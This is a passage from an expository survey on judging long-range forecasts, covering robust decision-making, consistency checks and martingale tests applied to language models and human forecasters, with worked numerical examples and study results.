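In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) suggest asking which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the future will bring. Their method for deep uncertainty, developed at the research organisation RAND, uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a policy with a guess about how the world works. The computer searches for scenarios in which a promising policy does much worse than the alternatives, and planners then revise the policy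 and repeat the search.

The resulting policies often adapt to new information. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive.

The sea defence example shows the appeal of this approach. The defence is worth its €30 million if Y has a probability above 0.3, so A would build it and B wouldn't. Suppose the city could instead spend €8 million on foundations now and another €27 million to finish the defence later if needed. The table gives the costs in millions of euros, including damage.

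| Policy | If Y happens | If Y doesn't happen | Expected by A | Expected by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 100 | 0 | 34.0 | 9.2 |
| Build now | 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Foundations first | 35 | 8 | 17.2 | 10.5 |

Starting with the foundations is by far the cheapest policy if A is right, and costs only €1.3 million more than the best policy if B is right. The city can choose it without deciding whose forecast is better. But this works only if planners can tell in time whether the defence will be needed, so they still need good shorter-range forecasts.

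The planners also need models to work out how each policy would perform. If every scenario contains the same mistaken link, a policy could do well in all of them and fail in reality. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this by including such a wide range of futures that one will be close enough to whatever happens, but planners can't be sure the range is wide enough. Some decisions don't have a cheap compromise like the foundations, so people still have to judge whether A or B is more credible.

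How much the available checks can help them depends on four questions that evidence can address:

- Are more consistent forecasters also more accurate when the outcomes are known?
- Can the way people revise their forecasts expose errors before the outcome arrives?
- Do forecasters who are accurate about the near term also make better long-range forecasts?
- Can something measurable today narrow the range of distant outcomes, as climate scientists hope to do with "emergent constraints", relationships across models between the present climate and future warming?

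## Do more consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, consistency checks could help someone choose between two forecasters for 2100. Researchers have tested for this link on questions that resolve within months, running the checks first and scoring the forecasts once the outcomes are known. They have mostly tested language models, because a model can answer thousands of linked questions in separate conversations, without access to its earlier answers.

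### How often language models contradicted themselves

Fluri and colleagues checked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, in four ways:

- **Negation:** The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1 (175 pairs of questions).
- **Paraphrase:** Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer (104 questions, each with three rewordings).
- **Monotonicity:** Some quantities can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record or the number of people who have climbed Everest. The models forecast 50 of these for five years between 2025 and 2040.
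- **Bayes' rule:** P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen (51 pairs of events).

They rated each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The table shows each model's rate of strong violations.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
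| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did better on every check, but only slightly on Bayes' rule. The rows aren't comparable with each other because each check has its own scale. The Bayes' rule rating is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold. For negation, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2.

Language models can give different answers to the same question by chance. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase check with identical wording four times. Chance explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

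The study couldn't show whether GPT-4's forecasts were also more accurate, because the outcomes were still years away. Chess gave some indirect evidence. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela Chess Zero examine eight times as many positions before each evaluation, which makes it play better, its inconsistencies became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. But they also found that among chess programs of different designs, stronger programs weren't necessarily more consistent.

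### Measuring inconsistency as a profit

Paleka and colleagues put all their checks on one scale. They imagine a dealer who uses the forecaster's probabilities as starting prices and changes the prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p earns log p − log F if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. It equals the guaranteed improvement in logarithmic score from the dominance theorem.

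If the forecaster gives a probability of a to an event and b to its opposite, the metric is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Suppose a, the forecast for an event, is 0.5 and b, the forecast for its opposite, is 0.6. The trader does best by moving them to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least that large. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but the trader's profit is 0.057.

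Their second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. A forecaster who simulated the world 400 times and reported how often each event occurred would be slightly inconsistent by chance. The metric divides the tested forecaster's discrepancy by a measure of the variation expected by chance, and the forecaster fails if the result is above 0.129.

Two of the ten checks are especially relevant to scenarios. The product rule requires the probability of both S (higher emissions in 2050) and Y (warming above 3°C by 2100) to equal the probability of S times the probability of Y given S, which is 0.28 in the running example. A forecaster who put the probability of both at 0.4 would score 0.016 on the arbitrage metric and fail the check.

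The implied forecast of 0.34 came from the expected-evidence rule, which is the law of total probability. The forecaster's direct answer of 0.5 fails this check on both metrics, with an arbitrage profit of 0.027 and a frequentist score of 0.25.

### Which checks predicted accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, most of them both with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. They left out any forecaster that did worse than it would have by answering 0.5 to every question, so the comparison covers 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions.

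The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform, arbitrage | Platform, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Product rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
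| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The product rule has a high correlation in all four columns. Ten checks, two metrics and two sets of questions give 40 correlations, so some would be high by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain four high values for the same check. The expected-evidence rule, the check we would most like to use on scenarios, has a high correlation in only one column.

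The two metrics disagree partly because the frequentist score grows roughly in proportion to the discrepancy, while the arbitrage profit grows roughly with its square. Suppose one forecaster answers 0.5 and 0.6 on each of ten negation pairs, and another is perfectly consistent on nine pairs but gives 0.75 to both sides of the tenth. The first forecaster does better on the arbitrage metric, averaging 0.010 against 0.029, but worse on the frequentist metric, averaging 0.14 against 0.08. A few large errors could therefore have changed the arbitrage ranking on the expected-evidence rule without much effect on the frequentist one.

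The small number of forecasters makes this worse. Even if the 14 forecasters were independent, an observed correlation of 0.20 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, and they aren't, since many are the same model with different instructions. But for the expected-evidence rule on the news questions, the correlation is close to zero with either metric.

The rule may also be too easy to pass. A forecaster who gives Y the same probability in all three questions satisfies it exactly, whatever probability they give the scenario. When the two events have little to do with each other, ignoring the scenario is also nearly correct. Paleka and colleagues had a language model select related pairs, but some of the links still look weak. In one example, the forecaster estimates the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of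 2027, given whether the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026. Here the check mostly measures whether a model answers almost the same question the same way three times.

The product rule is harder to satisfy without thinking than the expected-evidence rule. Even a forecaster who ignores the link between two events has to multiply their probabilities correctly and rate both happening as less likely than either one. Forecasters who commit the conjunction fallacy or always answer 0.5 therefore violate the rule. This could explain why it separated good models from bad ones more reliably. If so, the expected-evidence rule might do better on strongly linked pairs, such as emissions and warming, but that would need to be tested.

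### Whether the correlation would hold for 2100

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the two could correlate even if consistency measured nothing beyond a model's general ability. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and found correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The product rule's correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 are higher, which suggests that it measures something more than general ability, but with so few forecasters the difference is uncertain. The models also had different training cutoffs, and a strong model with older information can get a worse Brier score than a weaker one with newer information.

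The short time horizon is a bigger problem for anyone interested in 2100. On questions that resolve within a few months, a weak model may do badly because it misreads the question or reasons carelessly, which would also make its answers inconsistent. A forecast for 2100 is more likely to fail because of a mistaken assumption, which a forecaster can apply consistently to every question. We should therefore expect consistency to be a weaker sign of accuracy at longer range, though we can't tell from these results how much weaker.

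Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a search engine. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have summed to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.2 (the average squared gap was 0.047).

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports much better results on simpler checks. Most of the models it tested did very well at keeping their forecasts consistent with the facts that only one of several competing outcomes can happen, and that bitcoin is at least as likely to exceed $200,000 as $220,000. These checks compare outcomes of a single event, which probably makes it easier to detect how the outcomes are related. But a check that almost every model passes does not help decide which model to trust.

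### A test that ends in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published a benchmark for forecasts a few years ahead. They used a language model to write 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 2028. They then built 3,000 consistency checks from these questions, 300 for each of the ten rules.

The reported results cover one forecaster, GPT-4o instructed to reason step by step. By the arbitrage metric, it failed 66% of the product-rule checks, 49% of the negation checks and 35% of the expected-evidence checks. It failed only 7% of the checks in which one event implies another.

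Developers can already use the benchmark to compare the consistency of their models. Paleka and colleagues call it the best proxy available for comparing models' long-range forecasting ability, with many caveats. Once the questions resolve, researchers could test the proxy by checking whether models that were more consistent in 2024 made better forecasts three years ahead, as long as someone recorded forecasts from enough models at the time. Three years is only a small part of the time until 2100, but a strong correlation over that period would be much more relevant than results from questions that resolve in a few months.

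Developers could also train a model to pass these particular checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some of the questions secret in a future version.

### Giving consistent people more weight

Someone combining many people's forecasts could use the same idea. Karvetski and co-authors (2013) gave more weight to people whose probability judgments were more consistent, and reported that this made the combined forecast more accurate than a simple average. The method works without track records, which makes it attractive for distant questions.

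Weighting forecasters by consistency works best when inconsistency is a sign of carelessness or confusion. If some people in a group answer hastily, giving their forecasts less weight should help. Careful experts who have already checked their numbers would get nearly equal weights, and any disagreement among them would come from their views about the world.

The choice of checks also matters. The forecaster in the running example has a gap of 0.16 between the direct and implied forecasts of Y. The second forecaster from the first section gives Y a probability of 0.3 whether or not emissions rise, and so has no gap. Weighting forecasters by this check would favour the second, who may not have thought about how emissions affect warming. An organiser should therefore include checks that penalise such answers, such as whether forecasts change sensibly between low and very high emissions. Such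 checks would require some agreement about the climate as well as about probability.

### Making forecasts consistent on purpose

If inconsistency causes some of the inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program generates linked questions, asks a language model to forecast them all, and calculates the prices at which the imaginary trader would stop trading. The new price of the original question becomes the program's forecast. If the model gave 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, the program would forecast 0.45 for the event.

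They applied the program to GPT-4o-mini with a few of the rules, repeating the correction up to four times. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds, using the arbitrage metric.

| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule, before and after | Violation of the product rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
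| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each correction made the model more consistent on the rule it targeted, but enforcing negation more than doubled the violations of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Enforcing expected evidence reduced the average violation of all ten rules and improved the Brier score by about 6%. Paleka and colleagues had expected this rule to help most, because it brings other relevant events into the forecast. They still concluded that the program gave no reliable improvement in accuracy, which is reasonable given the mixed results from one small model.

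These results are compatible with the dominance theorem, because the theorem guarantees a better total score across all the linked questions and Paleka and colleagues scored only the original ones. Suppose the program moves an event from 0.5 to 0.45 and its opposite from 0.6 to 0.55, and the event happens. The Brier score for the event worsens from 0.25 to 0.30, while the score for its opposite improves from 0.36 to 0.30. The total improves slightly, but the forecast is worse for someone who cares only about the event.

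Enforcing negation may have hurt accuracy because models handle negated questions less well. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score on the opposites of questions (0.176) than on the originals (0.152), even though the two versions are equally uncertain. If GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness, the program was mixing the model's better answers with worse ones.

Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a sign that making a model more consistent on one rule might not make it more consistent on others. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

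### Using consistency to train a model

Developers can also train a model to be consistent instead of correcting its answers afterwards. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several attempts, including work by Betz and Richardson (2023), who made language models more consistent by having them learn from their own answers. This approach is attractive for long-range forecasting because developers can calculate a penalty for inconsistency without waiting for outcomes.

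Yuan and colleagues tested such a penalty together with real outcomes. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones: its opposite, alternative outcomes that together covered every possibility, and a series of broader or narrower versions. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group, including GPT-5.1's reasoning, and produced new forecasts. Its training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on resolved questions, consistency within the group, and staying close to GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

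They tested the system on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after the smaller model came out. To find out what produced the improvement, they also tested simpler methods and versions of the system with one part removed. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations where probabilities should add up to 1 | Violations between broader and narrower events |
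|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The full system was more accurate and much more consistent than GPT-5.1 alone, but the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. Without the penalty, the Brier score improved by about the same amount (p = 0.70 for the difference). When GPT-5.1 had to make its own forecasts consistent, they became fully consistent but less accurate. Access to the reasoning mattered far more, probably because it helped the smaller model decide which of the conflicting forecasts to trust.

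Training for accuracy alone roughly halved one kind of consistency violation. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question also improved both accuracy and consistency, since it reduces random errors. These results suggest that the correlation Paleka and colleagues found may arise largely because reducing errors makes forecasts more consistent, but forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't necessarily remove errors. The improvement from enforcing expected evidence may also have come mostly from averaging, because that program combined several forecasts too.

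The penalty was still useful, since it made the forecasts much more consistent without a detectable loss of accuracy. A planner would rather not receive contradictory numbers, even if they are as accurate on average as consistent ones. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test any rules about conditional forecasts, so their system might not resolve a conflict like the one between 0.5 and 0.34.

Training a model for consistency also makes consistency less useful for evaluating it. A model that passes many different checks may do so because it makes few errors, but after such training it may pass because its developer rewarded consistency. Evaluators can then no longer use the correlations measured in 2024 to estimate its accuracy. They could reduce this problem by using kinds of checks that the developer left out of training.

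Developers of a model that forecasts conditions in 2100 would have no outcomes that far ahead to train it on. They could train it for accuracy on short-range questions and penalize inconsistent answers to long-range ones, but which of the conflicting answers the model changed would still depend on what it had learned from nearer events.

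## Can the way forecasts are revised expose errors early?

Someone who forecasts warming in 2100 will probably update that forecast many times before anyone knows the outcome. Under the martingale rule, today's probability equals the average of the possible later ones, so the expected revision is zero. If someone could have predicted the next revision from the forecaster's earlier forecasts, the forecaster failed to use information they already had, and an evaluator can discover this decades before 2100.

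The rule also applies to the expected value of a quantity, such as solar capacity in 2040, as long as the target stays fixed. A series of one-year-ahead forecasts has a new target every year, so the changes from one forecast to the next can be predictable.

### Revisions that repeat themselves

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether successive revisions of macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts were correlated. They should not be, but 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation. An upward revision tended to be followed by another, which suggests that forecasters took in news too slowly.

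Forecasters can correct this fault by making the expected later revisions at once. Suppose each revision is, on average, 0.4 times as large as the one before. A forecaster who raises the probability of Y (warming above 3°C by 2100) from 0.34 to 0.39 can then expect further rises of 0.02, 0.008 and so on, which add up to about 0.03, so they should raise it to 0.42 immediately.

But averaging many people's forecasts can produce the same pattern even when no individual forecaster is slow to revise. In *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, Lahiri and Zhao (2020) studied 72 professional forecasters who made monthly forecasts of the American economy between 1985 and 2020. The table shows how much of one month's revision tended to reappear in the next.

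| Forecast | Individual forecasters | Average of all forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.024 | 0.417 |
| Inflation | −0.059 | 0.605 |
| Unemployment | −0.107 | 0.396 |

The average forecast moved much too slowly, while individuals overreacted slightly and then partly reversed their revisions. An average can lag in this way when people hear news at different times. Suppose half of a group hears some news in March and the other half in April, and each person correctly raises their forecast by 0.2 on hearing it. The group's average rises by 0.1 in March and by another 0.1 in April. Anyone who relies on the average could improve it by anticipating the second rise, even though no member of the group was slow to act on what they knew. Panels and forecasting websites usually publish medians or averages, so evaluators need the individual forecasts to judge the forecasters.

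Long-range forecasts often stay the same for years, but an unchanged forecast for 2100 is weak evidence that someone has stopped paying attention. Lahiri and Zhao found that 37% of the monthly revisions to GDP forecasts were zero, partly because the survey rounds answers to the nearest 0.1%. When they treated the zeros as small revisions hidden by rounding, their results hardly changed. Forecasts that people had just revised were also no more accurate than the rest.

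### A later forecast in place of the outcome

A forecast made shortly before an event can stand in for the outcome when an evaluator tests earlier ones, for the same reason that a calibrated forecast from 2050 could be used to score today's. Patton and Timmermann derive several limits that good forecasts must respect on average, over many events. Three of them don't require the outcome:

- The further apart in time two forecasts are, the larger the squared revision between them should be. Going from five quarters ahead to one quarter ahead should change a forecast at least as much as going from two quarters to one.
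- Forecasts should vary more as the event approaches. In the running example, the forecast is 0.34 today in every possible future, so its variance is zero. By 2050 it will be 0.7 or 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.0864.
- The variance of a revision should be at most twice its covariance with a still later forecast. If d is the revision and F the later forecast, Var(d) ≤ 2 Cov(F, d).

The last limit requires that revisions, on average, bring a forecast closer to its later value. Suppose the revisions between 2026 and 2030 have a variance of 0.01. Their covariance with the forecasts made in 2035 should then be at least 0.005. If the revisions were only noise, the covariance would be about zero and the forecaster would fail the test.

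Patton and Timmermann ran simulations with 100 observations in which they added the same amount of noise to forecasts at every horizon. The covariance test detected the noise in roughly 70–99% of cases, but the tests based on the first two limits rarely did. When the noise grew with the horizon, the test of whether forecasts vary more near the event also worked well, at least with eight horizons to compare.

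Patton and Timmermann then tested the Greenbook forecasts, which staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare for its policymakers, using 79 quarters from 1981 to 2000. Forecasts of the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, varied more at longer horizons, when they should have varied less. Revisions to the GDP growth forecasts were largest over the shortest span. When they combined all the tests, including some that used outcomes, they found significant faults in the forecasts of GDP growth, the deflator and consumer prices. Conventional tests, which compare forecasts with outcomes one horizon at a time, often missed these faults.

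Some of this evidence is fragile. Three of the five violations of the limits for the deflator disappeared when the sample was expanded to 89 quarters by including some with incomplete forecasts, though each of the three series still showed at least one significant fault. Central banks also often assume a path for interest rates, so a published forecast may be conditional on a scenario that the staff don't consider the most likely. In *Comment*, a reply to the paper, Croushore (2012) adds that the tests can reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. Nordhaus's test is more useful in this respect because it suggests how far to move the forecast.

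These tests can sometimes catch a forecaster who applies a mistaken model consistently. Patton and Timmermann give the example of a quantity that depends mostly on its value two periods earlier, and a forecaster who derives every forecast from a model that uses only the latest value. The average squared revision between the forecasts made three periods ahead and one period ahead should be at least as large as that between the forecasts made two periods ahead and one. Instead, it is 0.16 times the quantity's variance, compared with 0.19 times. The tests can detect the error because real data arrive between the forecasts and don't behave as the model implies. A consistency check on forecasts made on a single day would have missed it. But someone who forecast an unrelated series well, instead of the intended one, would still pass the tests.

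### How far a forecast should travel

For probabilities, there is also a rule about the total amount of movement. Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

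(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

Under the martingale rule, p − p′ averages zero whatever p is, so the right-hand side also averages zero. On average, total movement must therefore equal the total fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is revising too much, and one who becomes certain with hardly any movement is revising too little.

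Suppose a forecast rises from 0.2 to 1 in eight steps of 0.1. Its movement is 8 × 0.1² = 0.08, while uncertainty falls from 0.16 to zero. A consistent forecaster could produce this path, even though it looks like slow updating. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe reduces them to zero. If the forecast in our example can likewise only rise by 0.1 or drop to zero, it has a 0.2 probability of reaching 1. The other paths end in a sudden drop and have an average movement of 0.18. The average over all paths is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.16, as the rule requires.

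A single smooth climb therefore does not prove that the forecaster updates too slowly, but twenty smooth climbs on unrelated questions, with no sudden drops, would be strong evidence of it.

Too much movement is easier to prove, because a single series of forecasts can be enough. For a forecast that starts at 0.5, the expected movement until the outcome is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin show that a consistent forecaster's movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. A forecaster would have to swing between 0.3 and 0.7 about 17 times to exceed that, so only very erratic forecasters will fail this test on a single question.

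Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain this, since people's answers would have had to vary implausibly widely around their real opinions. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. The test is therefore promising for long-range forecasts, because an evaluator could look for the habit in a forecaster's answers to other questions.

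The geopolitical forecasters revised their forecasts too much, whereas Nordhaus found that forecasts changed too slowly. Averaging may explain some of the difference, and so may the strength of the news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most of a year's news is weak evidence about 2100, so we might expect forecasters to revise too much in ordinary years and too little after a real breakthrough. These errors could cancel out overall, so an evaluator should also test quiet and eventful periods separately.

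### Solar outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Through the 2010s it repeatedly raised its solar power projections for the same future years, and installations still grew faster than projected. This pattern resembles the slow updating that Nordhaus found, but it is weaker evidence of slow updating than it seems.

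Revisions to the IEA's main scenario are hard to interpret as errors because the scenario describes where existing and announced policies would lead, and the agency doesn't present it as a forecast. If governments adopt new solar subsidies between two editions, the solar projection should rise even if the agency's model is perfect. An evaluator would have to rerun the older model with the newer policies and count only the rest of the revision as a possible error, which could include an underestimate of how quickly costs would fall.

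The movement test also doesn't work on projections in gigawatts. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely under some process. Suppose an agency raises its figure for 2040 from 400 to 850 gigawatts. This is a huge change if the agency was sure the answer lay between 300 and 500, but a modest one if it thought 5,000 was possible. The test therefore requires the forecaster's variance as well as the expected value. For a yes-or-no event, the probability alone is enough, so the agency could make its record testable by publishing each year the probability that capacity will exceed 1,000 gigawatts in 2040.

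Nordhaus's test needs many revisions, though it doesn't need a variance. Four editions with figures of 400, 500, 650 and 850 gigawatts give three revisions, and so only two consecutive pairs to compare. Figures for 2035 and 2045 from the same editions would add little, because they come from the same model and reflect the same news. Projections for other technologies would help more. If the agency had also been slow to revise its projections for nuclear power and electric cars, in whichever direction, the cause would probably be its methods and not just a run of good news about solar.

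### Dates for advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI usually give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that it will exist. Published medians have moved both earlier and later in recent years. Such a move isn't necessarily a sign of error, although people often treat it as one. A median date doesn't have to follow the martingale rule, and it can drift later simply because the event hasn't happened yet.

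Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives 2046 as the median arrival date for advanced AI and thinks that, for as long as it hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving is the same each year. If it hasn't arrived by 2036 and they have learned nothing else, their median will be 2056, ten years later than before, even though their estimate of the annual chance hasn't changed.

The probability of arrival by a fixed deadline does follow the rule, as did the earlier forecast of fusion by 2060. This forecaster's probability of arrival by 2050 is 0.56 in 2026 and falls to 0.38 by 2036 if AI hasn't arrived. The chance that AI arrives before 2036 offsets that decline.

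Converting dates to probabilities also shows how large a revision is. With the same assumption of a constant annual chance, if the median moves from 2060 in a 2026 forecast to 2050 in a 2027 forecast, the probability of arrival by 2050 rises from 0.39 to 0.50. A move from 2150 to 2130 between the same two forecasts is twice as large in years, but raises that probability only from 0.13 to 0.14. The conversion needs more than the median, because forecasters with the same median can disagree about how likely the event is in the next ten years. Surveys should therefore collect the probability of arrival by each of several fixed dates.

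An evaluator must also include milestones that have been reached. The probability that an unreached milestone will be met by a fixed deadline tends to fall as time passes, so a test that looks only at such milestones, such as advanced AI, makes forecasters seem to have been predictably too optimistic. Adding the milestones that AI has already reached, each with a final probability of 1, corrects this by including the cases in which the forecast jumped.

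### Revisions within a language model's reasoning

Language models can revise a forecast in seconds, by writing out their reasoning step by step. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's first opinion predicts the direction in which the reasoning will move it. They fit a straight line,

change in probability = M × initial probability + constant,

and call the slope M the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.05, a forecast that starts at 0.8 will on average change by 0.03 more than one that starts at 0.2.

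The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. It was told to be critical of its first opinion, told to argue only for it, or given neither instruction. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

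When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling models to be critical made little difference overall, but debate helped. None of the 18 scores for debates about forecasting questions differed significantly from zero.

Entrenched models also made worse forecasts. When models reasoned alone about forecasting questions, an entrenchment score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. An entrenchment score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The link remained after He and colleagues controlled for differences between models, instructions, subjects and ways of reasoning. They could not show it for the papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.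 The link doesn't prove that entrenchment causes the errors, since poor reasoning may cause both.

The probability measurements are also open to doubt. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so its scores may partly reflect how one-sided reasoning persuades a reader. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78) and of two people (0.88 and 0.72), but all these readers might respond to one-sided arguments in the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

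The method is attractive for questions about 2100 because it doesn't require outcomes or years of waiting. The study cost about $1,500. But the models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so the score doesn't measure how well they would respond to a decade of climate data. He et al. leave that for later work. They also suggest training models to have a low score, but the score might then stop indicating accuracy, as with consistency training.

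### Too few revisions

People revise forecasts for 2100 far less often than models revise their answers, and this limits all the tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between successive revisions, an evaluator needs nearly 50 pairs, which would take about 50 years to collect from a forecaster who revises once a year.

The movement test has a similar problem. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. In the running example, learning in 2050 whether S (emissions above today's level) has happened produces an average movement of 0.0864, so an evaluator would need about 35 independent questions of this kind. If the only news by 2030 is that year's emissions, which moved the forecast of Y up or down by 0.06 in the earlier example, the movement is 0.0036 and the evaluator would need more than 800 questions.

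Forecasts of improbable events are even harder to test. One superforecaster in the conditional trees follow-up went from 1% to 4.2% on human extinction in less than a year. A consistent forecaster who starts at 1% can have up to a 24% chance of reaching 4.2% at some point, so this rise doesn't show that the superforecaster was erratic. Even if a consistent forecaster started at 1% and gave a forecast every day until 2100, their expected total movement would be only about 0.01.

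The obvious response is to pool revisions across questions, as Clements (1997) proposed in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* for cases where each event has only a few forecasts. This works best when the forecasts respond to different news. Forecasts on twenty questions about the climate in 2100 may all change when scientists publish a new estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. If the quantity that the evaluator averages has a correlation of 0.5 between any two questions, the twenty provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding questions about fusion, population and public health would help more than adding more about warming.

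Pooling can show that a forecaster generally revises too slowly or too much, but not that they do so on the question about 2100, where news is weaker and the forecaster never gets feedback. Forecasters' habits may also differ between horizons. In Lahiri and Zhao's data, forecasters tended to underreact to news about GDP growth 9 to 15 months ahead, although they overreacted slightly over all 24 months.

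Pooling also can't reveal a mistake before any relevant news has arrived. Forecasters A and B, introduced earlier, both give S a probability of 0.4 but disagree about how likely Y is with or without S. If S happens, A's probability of Y will rise from 0.34 to 0.7 and B's from 0.092 to 0.2. If it doesn't, A's will fall to 0.1 and B's to 0.02. Each forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in their own uncertainty, 0.0864 for A and 0.0078 for B, so both are revising exactly as they should.

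## Does near-term accuracy show whose long-range forecasts to trust?

Someone choosing between two forecasts for 2100 might prefer the one from the person with the better record on nearer events. This makes sense if the same skill makes both short-range and long-range forecasts accurate. Nobody can check this for 2100 yet, but researchers have compared people's short-range records with their beliefs about 2100, and have scored some forecasts made 25 years ahead.

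### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from events a few years away to human extinction by 2100. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

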